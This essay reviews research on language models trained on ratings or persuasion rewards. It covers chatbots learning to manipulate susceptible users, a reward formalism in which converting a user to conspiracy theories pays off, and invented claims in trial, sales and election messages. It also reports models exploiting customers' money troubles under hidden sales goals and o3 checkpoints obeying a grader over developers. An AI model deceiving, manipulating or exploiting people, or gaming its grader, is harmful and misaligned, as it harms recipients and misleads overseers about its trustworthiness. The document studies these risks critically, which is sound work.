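The obvious objection is that the experiment was rigged so that a chatbot trained to please its users could hardly have learned anything but manipulation. The booking tool always failed, harmful acts always felt good afterwards, and susceptible users reliably rewarded the worst advice. In the main version, the notes came close to labelling those users as susceptible.

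The researchers accept that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, but reply that the simulated users only have to resemble a small minority of real ones, since 2% was enough. Some people do reward answers that confirm their views, rate advice before its consequences arrive, or can't see what the software has done. A few may reward harmful answers on purpose. The outcome also wasn't guaranteed, because the chatbot started with safety training and had to produce harmful answers by chance before it could be rewarded for them.

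The reply is a good argument that this can happen, but it doesn't show how often it would. Real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are much rarer and noisier than the simulated ones. Companies also combine them with other rewards, and in ChatGPT's case the main reward had been limiting sycophancy. For a real chatbot to learn to target susceptible users, those users would have to rate enough answers, reward harmful ones fairly consistently, and differ from other users in ways the model can detect. Nobody has measured all three in a commercial product.

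The researchers could not ethically run the same experiment on real people. They point to a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on ratings learned to mislead human evaluators about whether the models' answers were correct. They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback, including Chai. This fits their results but doesn't show that the training caused the chatbots' behavior.

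### When a reward depends on a person's state of mind

Some of the same researchers had already explained in theory why a system might gain by changing people. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward for each action in each situation. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the reward also depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which covers their beliefs, emotions and preferences. If people judge each message as they feel at the time, the system maximises

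R(a₀, θ₀) + R(a₁, θ₁) + R(a₂, θ₂) + …

where aₜ is the message at step t and θₜ is the person's state of mind when they react to it. (The full version also includes the situation.) The system can raise the total by choosing messages the person likes, or by turning them into someone who is easier to please.

In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the first one, which earns −100, but it turns him into a believer, and every later one earns +100. If doing nothing earns 0, showing them at all H steps earns

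−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

This is positive whenever there are more than two steps. Over ten steps the total is 800, so the best policy is to convert Bob, although he would have objected at the start.

Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would prevent this. But if he already believed in conspiracy theories when the system learned his preferences, the system would keep feeding them to him and might stop him from changing his mind. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which version of a person's preferences to use. Each either rewarded some unwanted influence or was so restrictive that the system would often have to do nothing.

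They also considered making the system look less far ahead. If it looks only one step ahead, converting Bob gives a reward of −100, so it isn't worthwhile. But looking less far ahead creates other problems, and it is what makes a false booking claim rewarding.

We can't identify bad influence from the formula alone. If we replace the conspiracy theories with piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, the numbers stay the same, but most parents would approve of the lessons.

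Williams and colleagues tested only part of this theory. Their chatbot mostly exploited reactions that the simulated users already had, and conversations lasted one or two turns. They also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harm didn't increase significantly. Whether a chatbot would learn to change people's preferences slowly, over weeks of conversation, remains untested.

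### Newer models

Two studies from late 2026 examined related behaviour in newer models, though neither repeated the 2024 experiment. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to play the prosecutor in historical trials at London's Old Bailey court, with a fixed list of evidence. The reward was the rise in a simulated juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted.

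With a stubborn juror, that rise grew from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller of the two main models and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. Invented claims increased from about one per trial to more than six. As training continued, the models also got worse at recognising their own inventions as false, so some of the false claims were probably errors rather than deliberate lies. This resembles the distorted reasoning in the 2024 study.

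The defences worked better here. The best results came from combining guidance on honest persuasion, a few clean examples to imitate, and a penalty for dishonest tactics. Training the models to detect invented claims did not reliably help on its own. A judge could easily check for inventions against the fixed list of evidence, but has no such list for checking a chatbot's remark that subtitles are tiring.

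Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, studied targeting that comes from instructions instead of training. They gave 15 models a hidden sales goal and sent them pairs of customer messages that differed in one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now." They measured

targeting = increase in exploitative replies to the vulnerable customer − increase in such replies to the other customer

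where each increase compares replies with and without the hidden goal. An exploitative reply uses the customer's own situation as a reason to take what the company is pushing. In one example, a model used a customer's lack of money as a reason to accept a $150 travel voucher instead of a $420 refund.

Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 of them used customers' distress or money troubles to do it. The other model, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies. Across the nine open models, targeting was 6.7 percentage points for distress and 10.4 for money troubles. Customers who said they knew little about the subject were exploited slightly less than those who claimed some knowledge.

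Most current models can therefore already exploit a customer's disclosed weakness when a company gives them a reason to. Training on ratings would only have to teach them when doing so earns higher ratings.

### Siding with the grader

A model might learn which answers earn high ratings, or it might learn to work out what its grader (the automated process that scores its answers) rewards and supply that. The two are hard to tell apart while the grader rewards what the developers intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about the grader.

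The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, while the other copy's documents said the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a coding task.

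| Saved version | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke it if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version followed the grader much more closely, even against the stated wishes of OpenAI's leadership. The pattern was similar for harmless coding-style choices, averaged over 14 tests. Later versions sided with the grader more often when the documents put it in conflict with users or developers, but behaviour changed comparatively little over the run when the conflict was between two other parties. The strength of the trend varied between tests, and the results don't describe the released o3, which had safety training.

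The grader in this study was software, so the results don't show that a chatbot would form beliefs about individual users. But they suggest another reason good test results can mislead. The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, and a developer who saw only that result would have thought it trustworthy. Adding more honest examples to training might not help, because a model that does what the grader rewards would also pass those.

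## Messages trained to persuade or sell

Some agents work on behalf of a client, such as a seller or a political candidate, and write messages to persuade other people. The client's goal is a favourable response, so a reward based on that response can work as the client intended and still leave the recipient worse off.

### Training on simulated shoppers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article. In each setting, a model wrote two versions of the message for each of 1,024 sources. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people, who each chose the product they would buy, the candidate they would vote for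 or the post they would like. These people were not a representative sample of consumers, since one sample persona is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

In the simpler of two training methods, the model learned to imitate the version most of the audience chose. In the other, it also learned to predict the reasons each person gave. El and Zou tested the trained models on 1,024 new sources per setting and had GPT-4o look for harmful content. The table shows how often the trained model beat the untrained one, and how many of its messages GPT-4o flagged for misrepresentation (sales), populist language (elections) or numbers that were not in the article (social media).

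| | Win rate, winners only | Win rate, winners and reasons | Flagged before training | Flagged, winners only | Flagged, winners and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.1% | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 56.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 52.4% | 53.0% | 26.7% | 30.0% | 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.2% | 54.9% | 23.0% | 24.5% | 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 55.4% | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
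| Social media, Llama | 52.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

Invented numbers also became more common in election messages, rising from 5.7% to about 7% for Qwen and from 5.1% to 6.4% for Llama. Posts that encouraged dangerous or illegal acts became slightly more common too, but stayed below 2%.

The paper's summary overstates the trade-off. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% rise is from about 23 flagged pitches to 27 out of 1,024, which could easily be chance. The clearest change is in Qwen's social media posts, where the number with invented figures rose from about 17 to 49. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of at least 78. Llama's posts, however, became more accurate and won more often.

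El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income, and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation and populism rose again for both models. But invented numbers in election messages did not rise on average, and encouragement of dangerous acts fell slightly. El and Zou tested for populism by looking for phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken", which may be inflammatory without being untrue.

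### Do the audience's reasons help?

A choice between two pitches doesn't show which part of the winner appealed to people. El and Zou therefore added the audience's written reasons to the training loss:

loss = −log P(winning message) − λ × sum over 20 people of log P(that person's reasons)

With λ at 1, the model lowers its loss by making both the winning message and the reasons more probable. A model trained to predict reasons such as "I like that it's soft and flexible" may learn more about what sells than one trained only on the vote.

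Training with reasons helped only slightly. In direct contests, these models beat those trained only on winners 50.2% of the time in sales, 51.2% in elections and 51.6% on social media. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the messages, adding reasons gave no consistent advantage. The two methods caused similar harm on average, although the largest rise in invented numbers came from training with reasons.

Training with reasons could make a model more honest if readers objected to false claims, but these readers had little chance to notice them. In one example, the untrained model did not mention a watch case's material. The version trained on winners used the phrase "high-quality materials", and the version trained with reasons described the case as silicone, a detail missing from the product description. The simulated shoppers only picked a product and never received the case. El and Zou suggest that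 real users might penalize more made-up claims because they can draw on outside knowledge.

In the study's one test with people, 38 participants compared pitches by the untrained Llama and the version trained with reasons. They preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to its win rate in simulation. The significance test treats all 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 24. The result suggests that the persuasive gain carries over to people, but participants didn't buy anything, and the test didn't measure whether the false claims had helped.

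### Conversations that changed real people's views

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides much stronger evidence about people. In total, 76,977 British adults took part in its experiments, which used language models available by May 2025 and covered 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation in which the model argued for it. The persuasive effect is the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group.

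To make models more persuasive, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's view would move. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Chai's companion app had used the same technique to lengthen conversations.

For two open Llama models, the reward model added 2.32 points to an effect of 7.3 points, or about a third. For commercial models such as GPT-4.5, it added only 0.63 points to an effect of 9.8 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for choosing among them to matter much. Training the Llama models to imitate the most persuasive past conversations produced no significant gain.

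The share of accurate claims in the Llama models' conversations fell by 2.22 percentage points when the reward model chose the replies. Other ways of increasing persuasion reduced accuracy more. Telling models to use facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight strategies tested, but it reduced the share of accurate claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combinations would move people's opinions by 15.9 points and produce 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is almost seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

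The false claims don't seem to have caused the increase in persuasion. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasion rose with the total number of claims, by about 0.3 points per claim across the different strategies. But this can't fully explain the reward model's success, because it added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at that rate would account for about 0.35 of its 2.32 points.

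Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers paid people to take part. Someone who gets a campaign's chatbot on their phone may not talk to it for that long.

### What a reply rate rewards

Companies also use AI for cold outreach, which means writing to strangers who have not asked to hear from them. An advice article, *5 email deliverability mistakes killing your cold outreach* (2026), recommends reply rates, especially interested replies, as the main measure of success. An agent trained on all replies would have good reason to learn three habits:

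- **Urgency.** "We close the list tonight" gets an answer from people who would otherwise have thought about it and said no.
- **False familiarity.** "Following up on our call" makes people write back to ask which call.
- **Repeated contact.** If every email had an independent 3% chance of a reply, one email to each of 1,000 people would bring 30 replies, while up to nine emails each would bring about 240. The other 760 people would receive nine emails they never answered.

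In practice, the chance probably falls with each email. But an outreach agent loses less from repeated contact than an app does, because an app loses its own users' attention when they tire of notifications. The outreach company WarmySender (2026) offers a database of more than 200 million contacts, so a sender who wears out one person can move on to the next. *Dear Sir or Madam, please ignore the nine emails my AI wrote you* (Gupta, 2026) reports that a first sales meeting now takes six to ten contacts, up from one to five in 2018. We would expect such an increase if many senders were competing for the same people's attention, but it doesn't show that AI was the cause.

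### Evidence from real outreach and sales

There is little public evidence about what outreach agents learn from replies. The available figures conflict, and most come from companies that sell marketing services. Digital Applied's *AI SDR Real Performance* (2026) compared 50,000 AI-written cold emails with 50,000 similar human-written ones. The AI-written emails got fewer replies (4.1% against 5.2%) and more spam flags (8% against 3%). LeadHaste's *B2B Cold Email Reply Rates Jump 2-3x When AI Personalization Replaces Templates* reports two to three times as many replies with AI, but it compares LeadHaste's own clients with an industry average. Neither comparison shows what happens when an agent trains on replies.

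Two related systems learn from responses. *SalesLoop* (2026) describes a deployed model that is retrained every month on whether people became customers within 30 days. It chooses whom to contact but doesn't write the messages. Such a model could still learn to favour people who are easily persuaded, as chatbots did with susceptible simulated users. *Building AI Agents to Improve Job Referral Requests to Strangers* (2026) describes a language model that rewrites job seekers' requests and a reward model that predicts how likely each version is to earn a referral. Simple rewriting raised the predicted success of weak requests but tended to lower that of strong ones. Giving the language model well-written examples to follow avoided the drop, but the researchers had not yet tested whether job seekers received more referrals.

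The largest live test involved chat on shopping and booking sites, where customers had come to the seller. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes Javo, a sales agent trained partly on pairs of messages. The preferred message in each pair had come before progress towards a sale, and the other before the customer stalled or left. Between May and September 2026, 100 websites randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to Javo, to a general-purpose model (GPT-5.2), or to other conditions, including no agent.

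Javo increased revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%), and returns and complaints did not rise. Auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's messages and 0.56% of GPT-5.2's. They found banned pressure tactics, such as false scarcity, in 0.01% of Javo's messages and 0.05% of GPT-5.2's. But Javo had also trained on 34,000 examples of obeying limits, and software checked prices, discounts and policy statements before customers saw them, so these low rates don't show that training on sales alone keeps an agent honest.

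Tannenbaum founded the company that sells Javo, and the study had no independent statistical review. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Revenue per visitor was 16.9% higher with Javo than with GPT-5.2, which would mean that adding GPT-5.2 to a site cut revenue by about 6% compared with having no agent. The paper doesn't explain why.

### When is it legitimate to persuade someone?

Trying to persuade strangers isn't wrong in itself. A company may sell something that people need and haven't heard of, and a job seeker has to ask someone for a referral. A sender who says who they are, gives true reasons and accepts a refusal leaves the decision to the recipient. This can be true even if a reward model picked the wording, since people also choose their words to be convincing.

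An agent rewarded for sales can mislead people using only true statements. As it learns which facts produce sales, it will also learn which ones to leave out, such as a subscription's cancellation fee. A friend recommending the subscription would probably mention the fee, but the agent isn't rewarded for mentioning it unless customers would otherwise return the product. Recipients can correct for this bias only if they know who the agent works for.

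They should also know that it is an AI, although telling them may cost the sender money. Tannenbaum cites a 2019 field experiment in which telling customers at the start that they were talking to a bot cut purchases by more than 79.7%. An agent trained with sales as its reward could therefore learn to omit the disclosure if it controlled its own introduction. Javo could not learn this because its greeting always included the disclosure.

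Consent differs sharply between these cases. In the political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues obtained informed consent and debriefed participants. On the shopping sites, the owners gave written consent to the experiment, but visitors were covered only by privacy notices and consent banners. Someone who receives a cold email usually hasn't asked for the message, agreed to test its wording, or offered their reaction as training data. Even a reply of "please stop writing to me" can earn the agent a reward if the company counts every reply as a success.

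### Making complaints and falsehoods costly

A sender could subtract the costs to recipients from the reward:

reward = interested replies − a × opt-outs − c × spam complaints

In an invented example, a company sends each of two emails to 1,000 people. One is honest, and the other is written as a follow-up to a call that never took place. Let a be 0.2 and c be 2.

| | Honest email | False follow-up |
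|---|---|---|
| All replies | 35 | 60 |
| Interested replies | 30 | 36 |
| Opt-outs | 10 | 30 |
| Spam complaints | 1 | 6 |
| Reward after costs | 26 | 18 |

Counting only interested replies doesn't make the honest email win, but including the two penalties does. If the company sets both penalties at a quarter of these values, the false follow-up wins again by 31.5 to 29, so the result depends on how much the company thinks a stranger's annoyance matters.

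Google, Yahoo and Microsoft already require bulk senders to offer one-click unsubscribing and keep spam complaints below 0.3%, according to EmaReach's *Most Cold Emails Die Before Anyone Reads Them*. The false follow-up, with a complaint rate of 0.6%, would exceed this limit. But once an agent is safely below the limit, the limit gives it no reason to reduce complaints further.

An agent may also learn to keep annoyance from being measured instead of annoying people less. Some sales teams already remove unsubscribe links, according to *5 email deliverability mistakes killing your cold outreach*. In the example, removing the link would eliminate the six points that the false follow-up loses to opt-outs. This would lower its total reward only if more than three of the 30 people who wanted to opt out complained instead.

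Penalizing the time a conversation takes can also be useful. In *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations*, Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer (2025) trained a model to decide when a salesperson should give up on a call, counting each further moment as time taken from other customers. On past calls from a European telecoms company, the model would have cut total calling time by 36% and kept 130 of 132 sales. The aim was to save the company's time, but uninterested people would also have had shorter calls. This works less well for email, where sending another message takes almost no time.

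Checking messages against the sender's records could expose lies that people believe and so don't complain about, for example by showing that no call took place. The evidence from people suggests that such checks need not make messages much less persuasive, since made-up information did not make the Llama model more convincing. In simulated sales conversations, Javo scored 7.01 out of 10, compared with 7.13 for a version without the training on limits. On a separate test of following store policy, Javo completed 73% of tasks and the other version only 58%. Telling a model to be truthful is a weaker safeguard, since El and Zou's models had that instruction throughout.

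Checking individual claims would still miss the cancellation fee that an agent leaves out. Senders also have little reason to pay for checks that benefit only recipients, so outside rules matter. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce, which could cover the invented silicone case. AI companies can also refuse to train persuasive models. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the company rejected the election messages but allowed the sales pitches and social media posts.
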